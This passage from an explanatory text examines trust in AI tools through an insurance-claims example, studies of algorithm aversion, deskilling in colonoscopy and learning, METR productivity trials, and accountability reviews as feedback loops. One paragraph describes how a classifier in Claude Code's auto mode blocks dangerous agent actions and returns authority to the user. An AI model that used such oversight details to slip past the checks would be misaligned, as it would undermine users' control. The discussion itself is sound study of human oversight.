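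Thinking further ahead changes the calculation, because a trial that is a bad bet on its own may produce useful information. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose the clerk gets 85% of claims right, and the AI got 60% right when the clerk last used it. The clerk thinks there is a 30% chance that an update has raised this to 95%, and otherwise expects no change. The AI's expected accuracy is then:

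0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%

If only the next claim mattered, the clerk should not use the AI. But a trial on 20 claims would almost always distinguish an accuracy of 95% from one of 60%, and would cause an average of 2.9 extra errors (20 × 0.145). If the AI has improved, using it afterwards prevents 10 errors per 100 claims, so with a 30% chance of improvement, the expected reduction is 3 per 100. This would offset the trial's extra errors after about 97 more claims, which is one day's work in this office but almost five years' work in a department that handles 20 such claims a year.

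Refusing to try a machine again can therefore be sensible when cases are rare or errors are severe. It can also be sensible for the clerk but not for the company, if the clerk takes the blame for errors during the trial and the company gets most of the later savings.

### Algorithm aversion and its limits

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, especially after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. One proposed cause is that people expect machines to be flawless, so they take errors as a sign that something is badly wrong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect automation, and gives this expectation as a possible reason.

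Evidence from a forecasting task only partly fits the idea. In *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance*, Gao and Lee had 24 engineering students predict demand for a product over 75 trials. The students made a forecast, looked at the forecast of one of two statistical models, and then gave a final answer. Their first forecasts were 77% accurate and their final ones 86%. They could have reached 95% by adopting the better model's forecast in each trial.

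The students underused the models but did not avoid them. Their average compliance score was 0.3, on a scale where −1 means keeping one's own forecast and +1 means adopting the model's. For a final forecast between the two, this corresponds to moving 65% of the way towards the model's. Early failures had a lasting effect on trust, which for one of the models averaged 4.9 out of 10 when it failed first and 6.6 when the other model failed first.

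In other studies, trust grew despite errors. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes one in which people came to trust a robot more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed constant. In another, logistics professionals learned to anticipate an AI planner's suggestions and adjust them slightly, and their trust rose. Regular users can learn where a machine goes wrong, and its errors then do less harm.

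Losing trust in an algorithm after an error is not enough to demonstrate aversion to algorithms, since people lose trust in human advisers too. They must also forgive the same error more readily in a person. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues designed an experiment to make this comparison, noting that recent findings conflict with the idea that people expect perfection from machines. Participants in a simulated X-ray task received support that was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. The researchers described the support as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice.

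### Background running and small trials

The most direct way to keep seeing how well a machine performs is to let it run without authority. In the claims office, the AI would still propose a payout for every claim, but the clerk would settle all 100 and see the proposals afterwards. The office gives up the time savings while this lasts, and someone has to spend time comparing the proposals with the clerk's payouts.

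That comparison needs a reliable standard. Suppose the AI gets 95 of 100 claims right and the clerk gets 93, with no errors in common. They disagree on 12 claims, and the AI is right on 7 of them. If the clerk counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake, its accuracy will appear to be 88% instead of 95%. A lender has no reliable standard for the applicants it rejects.

Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start working with automation only once it is reliable enough, since trust is hard to recover after a poor start. This advice is hard to follow when a machine becomes reliable only through use. Running the machine in the background can also help if it can learn from cases that people decide, because it can then improve without making a poor first impression. If it can't learn this way, someone has to put up with its early errors.

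A small trial gives the machine real authority over a few cases, which also reveals consequences that running it in the background cannot. But people may draw conclusions too early. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment, participants judged a robot's reliability before they had enough evidence. A trial of 20 claims can distinguish an AI with 95% accuracy from one with 60%, but an AI with 90% accuracy would still get at least 19 right 39% of the time. An AI with 95% accuracy has a 64% chance of making at least one error, and a nervous office might stop the trial there. Fixing the number of cases and the pass mark beforehand protects against both mistakes. The same problem arises for any rule that restores authority after a cut.

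### Changing what the machine shows

A machine can also regain some trust without giving any evidence that it has improved. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a robot that delivered construction materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. When the robot apologised and displayed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. An apology is easy to produce, but it works equally well for a robot that is about to fail again, so it may make calibration worse.

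Showing people more of a machine's record gives them real evidence, but it does not always help. In the forecasting experiment, half of the students also saw forecasts from a model supposedly chosen by another user, who was in fact a computer program that alternated between the two models. Because the students themselves picked the better model about two thirds of the time, the extra forecasts often showed them the worse model's errors. They then gave less weight to the forecast they had selected, mainly in the first half of the experiment, when demand was changing sharply. Students told the researchers that the bad examples had made them more cautious, even though they had also seen good ones.

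This caution reduced use that was already too low. Gao and Lee say in their summary that it made final forecasts less accurate, but they found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. They conclude that sharing such information may help where people trust a system too much, but not where they trust it too little.

That suggests adjusting the display to the person's current level of trust. Akash, McMahon and colleagues built such a system in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020). Participants searched simulated buildings, some of which contained gunmen, and a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time. It could show its recommendation alone, with a bar indicating the level of danger, or with both the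 bar and seven thermal images from inside the building.

The system estimated trust from whether participants followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to respond. It then chose the level of detail expected to best balance accuracy and speed. About 200 people took part in the tests. They made the best decisions but responded slowly when they always received full detail, and were faster but less accurate with less detail. The adaptive versions fell between constant low and constant full detail on both measures. Designers could choose where in that range to operate, but adapting to trust did not remove the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

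The armour task also shows why increasing trust is the wrong goal for such a system. Half the buildings contained gunmen, so when the robot recommended light armour, the building was safe 70% of the time. Following that advice took an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, whereas heavy armour always took 7. Without further information, participants were better off ignoring the recommendation and wearing heavy armour. The images were useful because they helped participants work out when the recommendation was safe to follow.

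In the fitted model, a person with low trust rejects the advice 99.7% of the time and one with high trust accepts it 97.9% of the time, so the estimate of trust is little more than a measure of agreement. If someone rejects a recommendation because the thermal images clearly contradict it, the system's estimate is the same as for someone who distrusts the robot altogether.

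## How good results reduce checking and skill

An office that avoids using a machine gets little evidence of how well the machine works. Heavy use can also reduce this evidence, because people who are happy with the results check fewer of them and get less practice at the work. This creates two reinforcing loops, one through checking and one through skill, and both can run for months while the team's results look good.

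### Errors that nobody finds

In the claims office, the loop in which trust reduces checking can start with an improvement in the AI. Suppose the AI used to get 150 claims wrong in a month of 2,000, and an update cuts this to 100. The clerk opens every claim, but reads more or less closely depending on the previous month:

share of errors caught (%) = 20 + 0.5 × errors found last month

| Month | AI's errors | Share caught | Errors found | Errors missed |
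|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 150 | 80% | 120 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 45% | 45 | 55 |
| Eventually | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

From month 1 onwards, the AI makes 100 errors a month. The number found halves from 80 to 40, so a manager who counts found errors would think the AI had become twice as accurate. Wrong payments triple from 20 to 60, which is twice as many as before the update. Customers are therefore worse off, even though the AI is better. The loop gain is 0.5, so the initial drop of 20 percentage points in the share of errors caught grows to 40.

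Dividing the errors found by the claims checked does not correct the mistake here, because the clerk still opens all 2,000 claims. The apparent error rate falls from 4% to 2%, while the true rate stays at 5%. Complaints may not reveal the problem either. If one wrong payment in 20 leads to a complaint, complaints rise from 1 a month to 3, but about 8% of months would bring three or more by chance even if the average were still 1.

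The office could plant known errors among the claims to measure what share of errors the clerk catches. If the clerk finds 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%, then the 40 real errors found imply a total of about 100. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Researchers use the term "complacency" for insufficient monitoring of automation. In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed it mainly to how people divide their attention. Both experts and novices monitor automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. On this account, a backlog of other work could make the clerk complacent even if the clerk isn't lazy. Parasuraman and Manzey also linked complacency to automation bias.

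Studies of medical imaging offer some direct evidence that people look less carefully. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI help, and another in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI help. The mammogram result is the stronger evidence, because less eye movement could mean a more efficient search.

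### Skill that nobody practises

The second loop is usually slower. Delegating work to a machine gives the person less practice (minus), which lowers their skill (plus). Lower skill increases the machine's advantage over the person (minus), which encourages more delegation (plus). The loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. It resembles the unlabelled expertise loop in the military planning model, except that in that model a higher workload slows learning.

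Suppose the clerk gets 93% of claims right and the AI 95%, and they share the claims equally, so together they get 94% right. A year later the AI handles 90 of every 100 claims, and the clerk's accuracy has dropped to 83% for lack of practice. The team now gets 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 83 = 93.8% right, so its results have barely changed. But on a day without the AI, the clerk would make 17 errors per 100 claims instead of 7. The AI's lead has also grown from 2 points to 12 although the AI is no better, which gives the manager a reason to delegate the remaining claims too.

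The strength of this loop depends on how much skill people lose without practice and how sharply delegation responds to the machine's lead in accuracy. If people lose 10 points of accuracy when they stop practicing entirely, and reliance follows Gao and Lee's curve, which has a maximum slope of 1.28, the loop's gain is at most 1.28 × 0.10, or about 0.13. The loop then enlarges a change in reliance by at most 15%. Delegation would keep growing on its own only if the slope were above 10, as it might be for a manager who hands over a whole category of work once the machine is clearly ahead.

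The two loops also reinforce each other. A clerk who has become worse at settling claims will probably catch fewer of the AI's errors, which makes the AI look better.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known field evidence on skill loss comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. At the end of 2021 they introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and from then on they used it or not depending on the date of the colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

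| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6.0 percentage points in unaided examinations had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Someone who saw only the later period would conclude that the AI raised detection by 3 points, and might extend its use. But detection was lower than in the earlier period, both with and without the AI. Chance could explain both the 3-point difference and the drop from 28.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI if doctors in the unaided group were used to working with it.

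The study had no comparison centres without AI, so other changes could have caused the drop. The most obvious is the rise in colonoscopies from 795 to 1,382, which happened because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after AI use only in this study.

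Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. This is closer to complacency than to lost skill, and it might disappear much faster.

A Norwegian trial fits that interpretation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

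| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect on them may have been stronger and temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors hardly relied on the AI and so kept practising their own skills. The AI did not improve their detection rate even when it was on.

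Training with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who first trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Learners can hand over work they have never mastered, so the second loop may stop them from ever acquiring the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments that tested people after taking the AI away. In one by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in the later exam. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results by 127%, with no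 detectable loss in the exam.

Fan also describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz and did not finish significantly faster. In another, by Yizhou Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved people's essays without a detectable difference in what they learned.

Programmers may also remember less of what they produce with AI. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 26 students who wrote programs without AI with 29 who had AI assistance. Right after the session, 85% of the unaided students could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the assisted students. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. The unaided students worked almost twice as long on one task, which may explain part of the difference.

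Access to AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one learning session without AI raised students' test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test, but some of the advantage remained when the researchers excluded rule-breakers.

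In Fan's review, people who asked an AI for explanations or hints tended to learn more than those who asked for finished answers. Most of them chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may simply have preferred explanations. The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which participants could request help with logic puzzles. Those who requested help later solved 3.42 items a minute without AI, while those who did not solved 3.86. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the type of tutor at random.

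Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and distinguished those who used AI instead of practising from those who used it alongside practice. Programmers from the two groups can produce the same work with AI despite having different skills, so their output does not show which group they belong to. Yao's data suggest that supervised contests without AI admit only those who used it alongside practice. Delegation therefore seems to reduce practice mainly when the AI makes the attempt in the learner's place.

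### Felt speed and measured speed

Both loops respond to perceived results, and people can be wrong about how much a machine helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial they ran for the research organisation METR with 16 software developers. They completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task.

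Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. If so, perceived performance can keep trust high even when measured results are poor.

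The slowdown result is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

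Later estimates of the gains were larger. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the amount of code produced at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. The estimate assumes that code quality had not changed.

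That assumption matters because defects often appear later than the time savings. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, developers were still getting more done, but bugs per developer, incidents per code change and review time had grown several times faster than their output. The longer review times do not fit the simple loop in which good results reduce checking, though reviewers may have had more code to read.

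### Measuring changes in unaided skill

To detect the second loop, a team has to test people without the machine. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes four measures. The table applies them to the clerk whose accuracy dropped from 93% to 83% in a year.

| Measure | Formula | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Amplification Index | (team − better partner alone) / better partner alone | −0.011 | −0.013 |
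| Dependency Ratio | machine alone / team | 1.011 | 1.013 |
| Human Reliance Index | 1 − Dependency Ratio | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate | change in unaided human performance / time | – | −10 points a year |

Only the drift rate shows the problem. Di Santi and Florida recommend improving the team's performance as much as possible while keeping this rate at or above zero.

The measures have been tested only in a computer simulation, without human participants. The simulated workers learn about 48 times faster from tasks they do themselves than from tasks they do with AI, and they can lose skill by using AI. Because the simulation assumes that delegation harms skill, it cannot provide evidence of that harm. It was designed to test whether the measures can distinguish different patterns of AI use.

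The Dependency Ratio was 1.00 for workers who delegated everything and 1.48 for those who worked almost entirely alone. The least dependent workers scored higher because the ratio compares performance, not how much people use the machine.

The drift rate was −0.0004 with full delegation and 0.0001 with minimal AI use, a tiny difference compared with the variation of about 0.004 between runs. Yet the workers who delegated everything had hardly any skill left. Their drift rate was probably near zero because the researchers calculated it near the end of each run, when most of the loss had already happened. A drift rate near zero can mean that people have kept their skill or that they have little left to lose. An office can tell which is true by testing its staff before introducing the machine and comparing later scores with those results.

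Testing real people brings further difficulties. On a test of 100 claims, a clerk whose true accuracy is 93% would typically score between 88% and 98%, so a small decline would be hard to detect. People may try harder on a test than on an ordinary day, which would hide a loss of attention. They may also refuse to take part. One developer in METR's second experiment completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

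### When losing a skill does no harm

Losing a skill may not matter if the machine is reliable and the team has a backup. Most people who use calculators can manage without long division. In the claims office, handing every claim to the AI prevents 2 errors a day compared with a clerk in full practice. If the clerk's accuracy then drops to 83%, each day without the AI leads to 10 extra errors. Over a year of 250 working days, the office still makes fewer errors overall unless the AI is unavailable for more than about 41 days.

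Keeping some practice may be better still. If settling 20 claims a day is enough to keep the clerk at 93%, the practice adds 0.4 errors a day, or about 100 a year. That is worthwhile if the AI is unavailable for at least 10 days a year. If outages are rarer, the office could sensibly let the clerk's skill decline.

This calculation assumes that everyone knows when the AI has stopped working. It leaves out the days when the AI keeps running but makes more errors than usual, for example because of a new claim form. The argument holds only if someone can measure the AI's reliability without depending on the person whose skill is fading, because a clerk who finds 40 of 100 errors provides poor evidence that the AI is reliable. Whoever measures it must also notice a failure before it does serious damage.

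The fallback has to work when the machine fails, but a plan for the clerk to take over relies on the skill the clerk has lost. A neighbouring office is little help if its clerks use the same AI and have lost the same skill, and a second AI may misread the same form. The fallback also needs enough capacity, since a storm can bring more claims just as the system breaks down.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that organisations use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety without showing what the person contributes. If the person's checks achieve nothing, losing the skill needed to make them does little harm. But the organisation then has no human safeguard, and a required review may have become routine approval.

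In the Polish centres, the argument that AI's help outweighs lost skill is weak even if the AI never fails. Doctors with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance or a change in the mix of patients, but these data provide no evidence that the AI made up for a loss of skill. By contrast, a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain holds in routine work and the AI is always available, patients could be better off even if doctors' unaided skill declines.

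An office can also go years without noticing that its newer staff are unable to take over from the machine, because its experienced staff learned the work before the machine arrived and still can. Fan points out that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and cannot show whether newcomers are acquiring them. An office that relies on its senior clerks in an emergency therefore has to test its junior clerks without the AI before the senior clerks retire.

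## Accountability reviews as a balancing loop

When clerks decide how much to check, good results lead them to check less. An accountability review removes that choice. Every action the machine takes on its own adds to what a named person must examine and answer for, so checking grows with the machine's authority even if everyone trusts the machine. Maathuis and Cools describe such a loop, B2, but their printed equations omit it.

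### From authority to review and back

Suppose the manager lets the claims AI pay some claims without prior approval, and the clerk must review each of these payments the same day and sign for it. With more authority, the AI makes more payments (plus), so the clerk reviews more payments (plus) and finds more faults (plus). More faults lead the manager to cut the AI's authority (minus). The loop is balancing because it has one minus sign.

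The manager might tolerate 3 faults a day and apply this rule each week:

change in payments allowed per day = 10 × (3 − faults found per day)

If the AI pays 100 claims a day and gets 5% wrong, a clerk who finds every error reports 5 a day, and the manager cuts the AI's allowance to 80 claims. The AI then makes 4 errors a day, so the manager cuts the allowance to 70, then to 65, and it approaches 60, where the AI makes 3 errors a day. If an update halves the error rate, the same rule raises the allowance back to 100.

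However, the rule depends on how many faults the clerk finds, so the AI also gets all 100 claims if the clerk gets careless and finds only half of the faults.

The loop is open if the findings do not change the AI's authority. Suppose the manager files the clerk's reports, but a yearly contract fixes the allowance at 100. The clerk can still correct each wrong payment, which helps customers, but the AI keeps making 5 faults a day no matter how many the clerk reports.

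Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, has examples of both arrangements. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which a second AI model, called a classifier, blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user for approval again. This loop is closed because the blocks reduce the agent's authority, although software does the reviewing. Users can also write rules that permit whole classes of commands in advance. Outside auto mode, a rule that permits every command stays in force after a harmful command until the user notices the problem and deletes the rule.

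### Whether accountability improves checking

A review can also influence people before it happens, because those who expect to explain a decision may take more care over it. Experiments on accountability have mainly tested this effect. In these experiments, the review's findings did not change the machine's authority, so they cover only part of the loop.

The early experiments used simulated flights. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes one in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On 6 other events the aid gave a wrong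 instruction, which students followed 3.92 times on average. They underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces such errors. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that participants who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall.

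The effect was less clear among professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Professional pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Consistent with this explanation, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs than in studies where paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake.

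In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors unless they were held accountable. A balancing loop depends on this effect, because review matters most when the machine is unreliable.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found that the prospect of an interview changed how 40 people worked with an automated partner, even with no authority figure present. An office needs such effects to last for years, but Wilkins notes that nobody knew how long they last.

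Wilkins separates responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, being prepared to explain what one did. A recent medical experiment suggests that stating who is responsible has little effect by itself. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians ten written cases. For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2, and could revise their own if the two differed. The physicians were in four groups, which received different messages about who was responsible.

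| Message | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Prompts about responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Prompts at moments of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (confidence interval 4 to 21). Sharing responsibility made physicians' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Their accuracy was also lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Physicians in the shared-responsibility and prompted groups both revised their diagnoses more often than the others, but only the prompts raised accuracy, so the prompts seem to have helped physicians choose better revisions as well as make more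 of them.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had 24 physicians and the consequences were invented. Liu and Wu warn that people may learn to ignore the prompts. The prompts also cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because then there is no disagreement to trigger them.

### Accountable for accuracy or for speed

People usually answer for several things at once, and a clerk whose manager counts closed claims has a reason to check less. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this conflict in a formula. Let a be the chance that the machine is right and h the chance that the person would be right if they worked out the answer. Let c be what the effort costs the person, and s the stake, which is the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. A person who only weighs costs and benefits accepts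 the machine's answer if:

a ≥ h − c / s

Even someone who knows exactly how good the machine is will therefore accept some answers they could have improved. Accountability for accuracy raises s, which makes checking more worthwhile. Accountability for speed raises c, because every minute spent on one claim delays the others.

Suppose the AI is right on 95% of claims and a clerk who checks is right on 98%, so h − a is 0.03. Checking is worthwhile only if c / s is below 0.03.

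| The clerk answers for | c | s | c / s | Best choice for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05 | Accept |
| Wrong payments | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | Check |
| Wrong payments and slow service | 0.4 | 10 | 0.04 | Accept |

In the last row, the penalty for wrong payments is as high as before, but the speed target cancels its effect.

Holstein and colleagues then varied what people were paid for. In their experiment, 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and for each image they could accept an AI's answer or work out their own. One group earned a fixed amount for every correct answer. The other two groups earned half as much per correct answer, plus a bonus for correct answers they had worked out themselves. One of these groups could earn the bonus on any image, and the other only on images where the AI was unsure. All three groups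 could earn the same maximum.

| | No bonus | Bonus on any image | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance. The bonus on any image did not improve accuracy, partly because many participants chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. An office that pays clerks for each completed review could expect similar behaviour. The targeted bonus helped on the images where people had an advantage over the AI.

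The overall differences in accuracy are about a tenth of a standard deviation. They would normally be well within chance for groups of 60 people, although they are reported as significant in the paper's weighted analysis. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on any image. A manager who counted correct answers per hour would therefore choose the bonus on any image, even though it had the lowest accuracy.

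Time pressure may also make automation bias more severe. It appeared to do so in the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions*, where average performance fell by more than the pressure alone would explain.

The audience for the explanation also matters. Wilkins cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found that accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves but did not know to whom. For example, a clerk who knows that the manager wants fast payouts can prepare a defence of them.

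### One reviewer with 400 minutes a day

People spend more time reviewing when they are held accountable. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* reports an experiment in which 40 people managed resources with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy took longer to make decisions.

Suppose the insurance business grows, and the AI now also sends letters and requests documents. It gets 5% of its actions wrong. One reviewer has 400 minutes a day to check its actions. A full review of one action takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors, while a one-minute skim catches 20%.

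| Actions a day | Time for full reviews | Faults made | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 minutes | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 400 minutes | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 400 | 1,600 minutes | 20 | 4 (skimming) | 16 |

The loop works from 40 actions to 100, because the reviewer finds more faults as the AI's authority grows. At 400 actions the reviewer has one minute for each and finds no more faults than at 100, although the AI makes four times as many. The manager's rule then produces the same small cut at 100 and 400 actions. A manager who divides faults found by actions taken would wrongly conclude that the error rate had dropped from 4% to 1%.

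If a skim caught only 10% of faults, the reviewer would find 2 of the 20. More authority would then lead to fewer findings, which would lead to still more authority, so the same circle of arrows would be a reinforcing loop.

A reviewer can also have far too little time for a single decision. Cummings describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and they had confusing displays and too little training. Holding them accountable would not have given them time to check.

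The office would need four people working all day to do 400 full reviews, but if it hires three more reviewers, each action should still have only one named reviewer. People feel less responsible for a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Cummings suggests that the computer may count as another member of the group, so that people shift responsibility onto it as well, and recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision. The physicians who shared responsibility with the AI's developers may also have felt less responsible, though Liu and Wu did not measure this.

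### When a backlog slows the reviewer

Four reviewers may be too few if they are busy all the time. Models of human operators often describe workload by utilisation, the share of working time in which a person is busy. According to Wang and Kosowski, performance peaks at a moderate workload, because people with too little to do get bored and lose attention, while people with too much to do become overloaded. They trace this inverted-U relationship to the Yerkes-Dodson law from psychology.

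The 70% threshold in the search-and-rescue model by Gao and colleagues comes from earlier research on operators' utilisation. The model includes only the right-hand side of the inverted U, because workload makes little difference below 70%. For a reviewer with 400 minutes a day, 70% is 280 minutes, or 70 full reviews of 4 minutes each. If accountability lengthened each review to 5 minutes, those 70 reviews would take 350 minutes, or 87.5% utilisation. Because the earlier research involved people controlling machines, an office should treat the threshold as a starting point for its own measurements. Utilisation also leaves out time spent only monitoring a system, so it can understate how hard a supervisor is working.

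The inverted U affects the review loop when unfinished reviews pile up. As with claims after a storm, the loop between backlog and working speed is balancing at first and reinforcing past the peak, where a longer queue slows the reviewer, who has to re-sort the cases, answer people asking about delays and recover from interruptions. In this invented example, 90 new actions arrive for review each day:

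| Backlog | Reviews completed a day | Change in backlog a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | +5 |
| 20 | 90 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | −10 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 150 | 75 | +15 |

The loop changes from balancing to reinforcing at a backlog of 50, where the reviewer is fastest, but the backlog does not start to grow uncontrollably until it passes 100. Between 50 and 100, the reviewer is slower than at the peak but still completes more than 90 reviews a day, so the backlog shrinks, and it shrinks faster as the reviewer speeds up again. An office that checks only whether the backlog is shrinking would miss how close it is to uncontrolled growth.

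If one bad week leaves 150 actions waiting, the backlog keeps growing even after arrivals return to normal. To reverse this, the office must either keep new arrivals below 75 a day until the backlog is under 100 or bring in another reviewer. Cutting the AI's authority could backfire if the same reviewer must then approve each action in advance. Loop B3 in the military model carries a similar risk.

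### What approval rates show

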